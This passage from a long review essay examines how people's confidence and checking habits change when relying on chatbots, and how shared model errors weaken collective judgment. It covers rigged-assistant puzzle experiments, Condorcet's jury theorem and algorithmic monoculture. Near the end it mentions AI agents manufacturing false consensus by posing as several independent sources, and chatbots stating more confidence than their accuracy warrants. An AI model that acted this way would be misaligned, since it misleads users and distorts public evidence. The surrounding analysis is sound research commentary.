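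The effect of session order in the first experiment supports the idea that people were learning about the task. Partners' influence on requests for help differed more between the two sessions for participants who did the session without feedback first. Those who had already received feedback knew roughly how good they were, so they had less to learn from a partner's confidence. Someone who imitated automatically would have no obvious reason to stop after learning their own score. In the second experiment, the two sessions used different tasks, so knowing one's score on the first was little help with the second, and the order made no significant difference.

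The partners changed how sure participants were overall, but not how well participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones (the AUROC was about 0.66 or 0.67 with either partner). A trainee pharmacist whose confidence rose in this way would still be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, but too sure of both.

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* looked for changes in felt confidence by recording pupil size and brain activity as participants saw a partner's confidence, but its reviewers found it unclear how these signals linked the partner's confidence to participants' behaviour. Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious scientists find* reports experiments in which people with confident partners became surer and people with uncertain partners became less sure, and both changes persisted after the partner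 had gone. A general effect of practice can't explain changes in opposite directions, so these experiments are better evidence of a lasting effect than Li and colleagues' study, which used a single AI.

### From human partners to chatbots

These results may not carry over from human partners to AI systems. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people were less confident when they thought their partner was a machine, although the machine and the human performed identically. Friedemann and colleagues' participants also believed that their partners were about as good at the task as they were, which made the partners' confidence a sensible guide to the participants' own accuracy. A user who thinks a chatbot knows far more about medicines than she does has less reason to judge her own accuracy by its confidence. Alignment should therefore be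 weaker for her if it is a kind of learning, though automatic imitation or anchoring might affect her just as much.

Chatbots also usually express confidence in words, if they express it at all. Li and colleagues note that alignment may differ when an AI expresses uncertainty in words. An experiment with words would also help to rule out anchoring on a number and learning to use a slider as explanations, because neither could easily account for alignment with an AI that gives no numbers.

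Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, did use a language model. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive advice from a generative AI system or not. Advice made people more confident in both themselves and the AI. But the researchers did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so the result doesn't show that participants moved towards the AI's level of confidence. Participants also rated their confidence after writing a plan that could include the AI's suggestions, so some of the increase may reflect confidence in those suggestions.

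Some later work treats the effect as better established than it is. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) states that people who had worked with "high-confidence AI" in Li and colleagues' experiment kept their raised self-confidence afterwards. The experiment had no low-confidence AI for comparison, and the lasting effect was not significant among participants who got feedback. The paper calls confidence transfer "a robust mechanism" based on this experiment and one by Klingbeil and colleagues. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people relied too much on advice because it came from an AI, which is different from becoming surer of their own judgment.

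A more decisive experiment would randomly assign people to a chatbot that sounds sure, one that gives the same answers with hedges, or no chatbot. Participants would judge each question before seeing any answer, and could pay a small amount to check their judgment. A week later, they would answer new questions without a chatbot, again with the option to pay to check. If those who had used the confident chatbot checked less often in this second session than those who had used the hedging one, without being more accurate, the chatbot's confidence would have changed how sure they felt and not just how they filled in a rating scale.

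## How reliance changes the way people check and judge

Young children are selective about whom they believe. In experiments that Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris reported in 2005, preschoolers heard one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, such as calling a ball a shoe. When the two speakers then gave different names for an object the children had never seen, four-year-olds tended to believe the one who had been right. Susan Birch and colleagues found in 2010 that even two-year-olds preferred to copy an adult who handled objects confidently over one who seemed unsure. In a later experiment by Birch's group, children chose between a confident speaker and a hesitant one who had been more accurate before. Five-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to side with the hesitant speaker.

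Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people learn by copying those with prestige. A novice hunter may not be able to tell who hunts best, but he can see whom the others listen to and copy that man. Because he can't tell which of the man's habits bring success, he copies many of them, including some that don't help him hunt.

A learner can copy a belief or a way of inquiring. When a trainee pharmacist asks a senior colleague about two drugs, she may also see her colleague open a handbook and ask about the patient's kidneys. A chatbot can give her an answer with an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the answer was produced. She can therefore take beliefs from it without learning how to check them. Using it may still change how she inquires, because getting instant answers gives her less practice at looking things up.

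A wrong belief about two drugs does harm only when those drugs come up, while a habit of not checking affects every later question. Researchers can detect a copied belief by comparing a person's answer with the chatbot's. To detect a changed habit, they need to ask the person new questions, preferably some time later and without the chatbot.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026) report the largest set of experiments on how readily people adopt a chatbot's reasoning in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system. They predict "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

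The three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small online group that repeated the first experiment. Everyone tried seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose to consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

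In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. In the other two, everyone had the assistant for all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the comparison. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that participants answered correctly.

| Experiment and condition | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2, no time limit* | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
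| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle* | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

*In these rows, the figures with the assistant cover only people who consulted it at least twice.

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives the fall as 15). People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles where it was available, and these figures include the puzzles where they didn't.

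Press reports have said that people accepted about 80% or 73% of the assistant's wrong answers. Both figures come from the paper, which reports 79.8% for the first experiment and 73.2% for all the experiments pooled. They count only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. In the first experiment, participants adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which the assistant had one ready, whether or not they consulted it.

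Even the lower figures overstate how often the assistant changed anyone's mind for the worse. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then heard the same from the assistant counts as having followed it. Dividing the 14-point fall by the share of puzzles on which people consulted the assistant gives a fairer estimate of about 27 right answers lost per 100 consultations when the assistant was wrong, assuming that people who didn't consult it were unaffected. The same calculation gives about 46 right answers gained per 100 consultations when it was right.

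Shaw and Nave didn't measure scrutiny directly either. They classified a response as surrender if the person gave the assistant's wrong answer. This measure includes people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, and it excludes people who adopted right answers without thinking about them.

### Confidence, time pressure and rewards

In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers had been wrong. Shaw and Nave stress that confidence rose even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. But people with the assistant also got about 51% of the puzzles right, some 5 points more than people without it, because the right answers helped more than the wrong ones hurt. If we read the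 confidence ratings as probabilities, this gain in accuracy justified a little under half of the 12-point rise in confidence.

In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle. They were again more confident with the assistant (82%) than without it (78%), and about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. They were still more likely to be right when they felt more confident.

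Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles with or without the assistant. But when the assistant was right, people who used it often did far better under the time limit than people with unlimited time and no assistant. In that experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). In the pooled analysis, however, the limit made them less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

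In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and got immediate feedback on every answer. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, and followed right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that incentives and feedback reduce surrender. But these participants were also much better than the others at solving the puzzles without an assistant. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 64% to 46%, a fall of 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others. This difference could be chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm to people with incentives and feedback. They may have rejected more of it mainly because they solved more puzzles themselves. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

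People who trusted AI more followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did better on a short reasoning test, were less affected by its errors.

Reliance on AI may also make people less willing to suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. Hardwig's layman is supposed to suspend judgment when he has no good reason to choose between experts, but he is less likely to do so if an AI answer is always available.

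### Judging one's own performance

People can also overestimate how well they are doing with an AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once for each problem. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77).

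Participants in the second study overestimated their scores by just under four points on average, whether or not they used ChatGPT. The study had 452 participants, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The group with AI scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while the group without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. This doesn't support the claim in the title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites this work as evidence that the gap between actual and estimated performance widens with AI, but these averages show no widening.

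Much of the participants' apparent overconfidence in themselves may have been overconfidence in ChatGPT, though. In the first study, they also estimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. Their average guess was 17.7, and the true figure was 13.7. A few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the groups with no sign of such entries also guessed about 18. People who take most of their answers from ChatGPT and think it gets 18 out of 20 will naturally think they did well too.

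Before the task, participants thought they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, and they still thought so afterwards, which also supports this reading. If users come to mistake a chatbot's ability for their own, as some writers worry, it takes longer than one session of 20 problems. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at estimating their scores.

In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026), participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help with memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. Those who delegated only the judgment became overconfident, while those who delegated both memory and judgment became underconfident. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't establish, is that people who keep the facts of a case in mind feel they have done the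 work even if the conclusion came from the machine, whereas people who delegate everything have little of their own to feel sure about. The results do count against any simple rule that AI makes people overconfident.

Some kinds of help improve people's judgment of their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues had experts make predictions in their own field, and the experts could delegate each one to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI made its predictions understood their own ability better and delegated more effectively. They benefited mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from them. An expert who learns that the AI uses a factor she has been ignoring has a reason to reconsider her own method. A chatbot usually explains its answer by justifying it, which gives her no such comparison.

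### Lasting habits or effects of one session

None of this yet shows a lasting habit. Shaw and Nave's participants did seven puzzles, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants worked for less than an hour on average. Neither team retested them later, and Shaw and Nave call for studies of repeated use.

Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely think about each recommendation an AI makes and instead develop general rules about when to follow it. Such a rule could become a habit that outlasts the session in which it formed. But their experiment also suggests that people's behaviour depends heavily on the tool's design. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design forced them to engage more thoughtfully with the AI's explanations. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants to please its users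 has little reason to adopt them.

The best evidence of effects that remain after people stop using AI concerns skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse when they later worked without it. A version designed to make students reason before it revealed answers largely avoided the loss. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors in several hospitals whose unaided performance in colonoscopy declined after they used an AI system. That study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain the decline. The system also detected growths in images rather than answering questions.

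Losing a skill is different from losing the habit of checking, although the first can lead to the second. A student who can't solve an equation can't spot a wrong solution, however willing she is to look for one. But she might check more carefully if she knows her mathematics is weak, and the evidence that AI harms this kind of self-knowledge is mixed. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. Every group slightly underestimated its scores, by 0.9 points in the group without AI and by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the four groups with it. The difference was not significant, and neither was the difference in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

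*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes "metacognitive laziness", in which quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from a survey taken at one time whether relying on AI made people less critical or less critical people relied on it more.

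People seem to pick up chatbots' vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in academic talks and podcasts used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and people can adopt a word without adopting a way of thinking. Copied hedging would matter more. Someone who reads many unhedged answers might start to leave out "I think" when she tells others her beliefs, even if she feels no surer. To test this, researchers could give participants either a confident chatbot or a hedging one, ask them to explain something to a friend later, and count the hedges. They would also need to ask how sure participants were, since greater self-confidence alone might make them hedge less.

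### When deference is rational

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best thing to do, even though "surrender" sounds like a failing. Hardwig would agree, and Linda Zagzebski went further in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argued that when someone is more likely than I am to get a question right, that person's belief should replace my own reasons instead of being added to them.

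Overriding a more accurate source at random lowers accuracy. If a chatbot is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 60%, and their errors are independent, the chatbot is right in 86% of their disagreements. Overriding it helps only when the user has some sign that a particular answer is wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues' results fit this. ChatGPT alone scored 13.7 on the logic problems, slightly above the average for participants who used it in either study. Copying its answers would not have lowered their average score.

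Shaw and Nave's participants also had better reasons to defer than the word "surrender" suggests. They didn't know that the researchers had made the assistant give wrong answers, and an ordinary chatbot would probably have solved most of these puzzles. Even the rigged assistant was right about half the time, slightly better than people working alone. Given how people used it in the first experiment, any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their accuracy.

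These participants are open to criticism because the answers were easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat a dollar more, the two cost $1.20, not $1.10. The argument for deference compares the source's judgment with the user's own, but a user can often consult the source and then check its answer. The chatbot is surely a better judge of drug interactions than the man with the painkiller, so he shouldn't overrule it on a hunch, but he also has a leaflet he can check. Suppose the chatbot is wrong about one such question in 20 and a minute with the leaflet would reveal four out of five of these errors. He would then spend about 25 minutes reading for each error he caught. That is worth doing when an error could put him in hospital, but not when the worst result would be watching a dull film.

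Jennifer Lackey argues against Zagzebski that a person who sets aside all her own reasons can't notice when an authority says something outrageous. This seems right. Even someone who defers on nearly every answer needs enough judgment of her own to recognise when she shouldn't. Deference also makes less sense for people who need the skill themselves. A trainee pharmacist will one day have to catch other people's errors, so being given an answer she could have worked out helps her less than it helps a customer.

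Deference is rational only while the source remains better than the user, and a user who has stopped checking can't tell whether it still is. Published tests may not cover her questions or the latest model, but a few random checks would help. Someone who asks a chatbot 400 questions a year and checks one in 20 at random will check 20 answers. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, she should find about one error. If an update has reduced its accuracy to 70%, she should find about six, enough to make her suspicious. She would probably miss a fall to 90%.

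## When one model answers many users

Suppose the man with the painkiller asks two friends, instead of a chatbot, whether the two drugs are safe together. Each friend is right about such things 80% of the time, and he starts with no idea either way. When the first friend says yes, he should be 80% sure, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the second friend checked separately and also says yes, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and he should be about 94% sure. Then he learns that both friends asked the same chatbot and repeated its answer. If the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, he has heard one answer twice and should go back to being 80% sure.

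Agreement between witnesses is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Accurate witnesses agree because they are describing the same facts, so the value of a second witness's agreement depends on how likely it would be if the first were wrong. Suppose the chatbot generates a new answer for each friend, and repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. The second friend's report then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 0.95/0.90, and the man should be about 81% sure of it.

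A friend who relied on the chatbot can still add evidence if she would have noticed a mistake. If she is a nurse who would repeat every right answer but reject half of the wrong ones, her agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right to 8 to 1, and he should be about 89% sure.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how powerful independent errors can be. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, states his jury theorem for a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. It makes three assumptions about the voters:

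- They are equally competent.
- Each is more likely to be right than wrong.
- They vote independently.

By the theorem, the probability of a correct majority then rises with each increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 92% with 11, and more than 99.99% with 101.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in tension. If all the voters have read the same misleading leaflet, their votes are independent only when we hold the leaflet fixed and look at what else influenced each of them. But most people who have read the leaflet may well be wrong. They conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

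Error correlation is the degree to which two sources are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. If *n* sources each make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and each pair of sources has an error correlation of *r*, then averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, but if the errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.25, averaging ten sources reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones, and adding more sources never reduces it more than four (1/*r*) independent ones would.

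### When voters defer to a model

Suppose that a large group votes on a yes-or-no question. Each voter alone is right 70% of the time, but a share *d* of them vote for whatever a model says, and the model is right 85% of the time. When the model is wrong, only the other voters can be right, and 70% of them are. The majority is therefore right only if

$$0.7\,(1-d)>0.5,\quad\text{that is,}\quad d<1-\frac{0.5}{0.7}\approx 0.29$$

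| Share who defer | Average accuracy of a voter | Voters who are right when the model is wrong | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 73% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 76% | 42% | 85% |
| 100% | 85% | 0% | 85% |

Each person who defers gains 15 percentage points in accuracy, but once more than about 29% have deferred, the group loses about 15 points. No voter has a reason to vote independently for the group's sake, because one more independent vote makes almost no difference to a large majority.

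This is a version of the opinion-leader model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989. Karge uses a generalized theorem with the same threshold and calculates how much correlation between voters a given amount of deference produces. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation is the square of the probability of following the leader, so a 30% probability produces a correlation of only 0.09. In the example above, the correlation at the threshold is even lower, about 0.05.

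Just past the threshold, a huge group with a correlation of 0.05 reaches a correct majority only 85% of the time. The effective-number formula equates this group to about 18 independent voters, who would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time at the same average accuracy. The formula describes the error of an average, and the average correlation can be low even when a large bloc of voters is sometimes wrong all at once.

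The threshold depends on how accurate the independent voters are and on which voters defer. The example assumes that the voters who don't defer are right 70% of the time even on the questions the model gets wrong. If the model learned its mistakes from people, those questions are probably hard for people too. If only 60% of independent voters get them right, the threshold falls to about 17%. It rises if the less reliable voters are the ones who defer. Suppose half of the voters are right 90% of the time, the other half guess, and only the guessers defer. The threshold is then 40% of all voters.

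Whether the group's loss matters depends on whether anyone uses the majority's answer. A family of three would do better to ask the model (85%) than to vote (78%), although seven independent voters would do better than the model (87%). People deciding what to take for their own back pain don't vote. If a thousand of them answer the same question on their own, about 300 will be wrong. If they all ask the model, an average of 150 will be wrong, but in any given case either everyone will be wrong or no one will. Deference halves the expected number of mistakes, but it also removes the people who could have told the others that something was wrong.

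*Are good leaders truly good*, a study of opinion leaders who give public signals to all voters, concludes that "a good leader may be bad, and a bad leader may be good". For example, few voters who are right 70% of the time would follow a model that is right 60% of the time, so the model would do the group little harm.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

If different models made independent mistakes, users who chose different chatbots would keep some of the group's diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested for this independence using 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), then correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations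 were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77.

Some of the models might have seen the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence, and when he excluded them, the mean correlation was 0.78. He concludes that the models work as a single oracle with noise, and puts the effective number of models at about 1.3. But the formula above gives an effective number of 1.18 for three models with a correlation of 0.77, and 1.3 is the limit as the number of models grows.

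The correlation of 0.77 is much weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks. Two forecasts of one event share its outcome. If the event happens, both errors are negative, and if it doesn't, both are positive. This makes the errors correlate even when the forecasts have nothing to do with each other or with the event. For such uninformative forecasts, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\text{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\text{Var}(\text{outcome})+\text{Var}(\text{forecast})}$$

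A correlation near 0.77, the figure Spiro found, does not require any common source of error. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two programs ignore the questions and each independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is about 0.083, so the correlation between the two programs' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. The three models were not guessing, because their Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 were well below the 0.25 one gets by always saying 50% (lower is better).

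Spiro's figure of 0.77 shows that averaging the three models would improve their scores only slightly, but it can't show whether they make the same mistakes for the same reasons. To test that, one could take only the events that happened and check whether the models gave low probabilities to the same ones, then do the same for the events that didn't happen. Spiro does not report this. He compares his figure with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in other research, but a fairer comparison would calculate the human figure from the same questions in the same way.

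#### Whether the errors spread to people

In his second study, Spiro tested whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the last Metaculus community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had moved in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but this could have been because the models' forecasts tended to point towards the truth and people learn more as an event approaches. After Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the community had moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

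This is little reassurance, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% movement away from the models to about 7% towards them. Spiro suggests repeating the test with about 500 questions, but by the same method he used to calculate the 23%, the test would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

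Another problem is that the later forecasts begin in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, when nobody could have consulted the 2025-era models used for comparison. The forecasters were also unusually good. Their community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to defer to a model. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about ordinary users today.

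A third study compared biases by subject. Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as the models (a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects), but afterwards it did not (−0.28). Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases, so people who consult a model may only have their own prejudices confirmed. This is plausible, but five subjects is a very small sample, and the change between periods was not significant. The study also has the same flaw as the first. It gives one figure for the models' bias in each subject, and if that figure pools both periods, about three-quarters of the questions behind it date from before ChatGPT. The models and the earlier forecasters would then be judged on mostly the same outcomes, which would raise the first correlation.

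### Wrong answers that models share

Multiple-choice tests provide better evidence, because two models can both be wrong without choosing the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a direct relationship between them.

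In a benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who doesn't know the law can't tell which model that is.

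Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and would attract models even if they had been developed in isolation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often a pair of models shares a wrong answer with how often the other models share one on the same questions. A pair that exceeds this baseline has something in common beyond the question. The cause makes no difference to a user who wants a second opinion, because a second chatbot that makes the same mistake as the first does not help him avoid it.

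### Several advisers who agree too often

A user can sometimes detect dependence among AI advisers from how often they disagree. In a purely theoretical paper, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers take each side of a yes-or-no question. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split on about 61% of questions.

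As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, and the advisers' accuracy determines which does so faster. If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely, at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time and at six if each is right 60% of the time. A user could easily take such a split as a sign that the panel has failed, and a close vote does give him some reason for caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only about 85% of the time after a vote of 8 to 6.

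Too little disagreement is also informative. Five independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time should be unanimous on only about a third of questions (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a user asks 50 questions of five chatbots with the same accuracy and they are unanimous on 45, he has reason to suspect that their errors are correlated. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit" and warn that easy questions and unequal accuracy can also produce one. If most of the 50 questions are so easy that the chatbots nearly always get them right, their unanimity is harmless.

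When a user asks one chatbot the same question many times, the answers can be statistically independent, in the sense that each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and still be useless as corroboration. If the model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, a hundred draws will make the user nearly certain of that answer. Repetition shows which answer the model gives most often, which is a guide to the truth only on questions where the model is right more often than wrong.

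### Shared algorithms

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a similar conflict between individual and collective interests in hiring. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm of this kind that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms together would hire better candidates if neither used it.

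When two firms hire from the same ranking, the one that hires second has to take the ranking's second choice. If their rankings are independent and have different candidates at the top, the second firm gets its own first choice. Sharing an algorithm can make the firms worse off under two conditions. The first is that the second firm's own first choice is better on average than the shared ranking's second choice. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. The loss doesn't require a sudden shock or unusual failure, but it occurs only if the algorithm's advantage in accuracy is small. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain.

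This proof does not transfer directly to belief, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of people can believe a true answer about painkillers. But the choice has the same structure. A person who gives up her own judgment for a slightly better shared one considers the accuracy she gains and ignores how her independence benefited others.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared algorithms against several objections. They accept that many different algorithms use information better than one algorithm of the same quality, but note that different algorithms, and the people they replace, also make correlated errors, and that firms can look for new information when it would give them an advantage. One algorithm can also combine the judgments of many. In their simulations of a market with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking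 that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that shared algorithms seem to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies.

A language model resembles such a combined ranking to some extent, since it learned from many writers. But an average preserves diversity only if its estimates are independent and sensibly weighted. When a thousand websites copy a claim from one another, it can look like a thousand separate opinions.

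The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about exploration. Suppose the better of two remedies for back pain happens to do badly in its first few trials. If everyone follows advice based on the same records, everyone may switch to the other remedy, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with separate records would be less likely to give up on the same remedy at once. A shared source can therefore do harm even if each answer is the best that the evidence so far allows.

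### What testimony theory leaves out

Most theories of testimony concern what entitles one hearer to believe one speaker. They can assume that the hearer, or someone he knows, will eventually learn what sort of source the speaker is. But when one source answers millions of people, each hearer sees almost none of its track record.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one drug question in 2,000. A user who asks it 50 such questions has about a 2.5% chance of receiving a dangerous answer, and may not notice if it happens. A million questions from all users would produce about 500 dangerous answers. If users recognised and reported one in 50 of these, the company would receive ten reports. The company could therefore have good evidence against a particular answer while the users who rely on it have no reason to doubt it.

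This is a problem for default entitlement, which lasts until the hearer has a defeater. Doubts he ought to have also count as defeaters, but a user can't be at fault for missing a complaint in a company's inbox. He is arguably still justified, since he has done nothing wrong, but his justification then protects him much less against error, because the defeaters exist and he does not have them. A theory for such sources needs a condition on the surrounding system as well as on the hearer, namely that somebody collects error reports, checks them, and either corrects the source or warns its users. A user who knows that no such system exists has a reason to trust the source less, whatever his own experience of it.

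A chatbot's reputation could help a user judge its reliability, but only to the extent that the people who create that reputation judge independently. If a thousand users recommend a chatbot because its answers sounded right to them, they could all be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer who checks the answers against a newspaper may also be less independent than she thinks. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles in 2025. They also warn that AI agents could create a false consensus by producing material that seems to come from several independent sources.

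A second gap concerns answers that vary with the user. A chatbot's reply can depend on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and what it has stored about the person. One user's good experience is therefore weaker evidence for another, who may get a different answer to what he thinks is the same question. Users who receive different answers won't all make the same mistake, but this helps only if the variation is unrelated to what they already believe. Suppose one friend expects the two drugs to be safe and asks, "These are fine together, aren't they?", another expects the opposite, and the chatbot agrees with both. Neither has learned anything, but each now thinks that an outside source supports her. Marchal and colleagues fear both that personal assistants will confine people to views they already hold and that models will be so alike that everyone frames problems and weighs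 evidence in the same way.

The third gap concerns confidence. Pharmacists are overconfident to different degrees, and a customer who hears one hesitate may ask another. A chatbot that states 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time misleads all its users in the same direction. Even a well-calibrated model may hedge in a way that suits some users and not others, because the harm from a wrong answer varies between them. A pharmacist can be more cautious with a frail customer, but a developer who sets one rule for when a model says "I'm not sure" has in effect chosen one balance of risks for everybody, unless the model also gives a probability that users can weigh for themselves.

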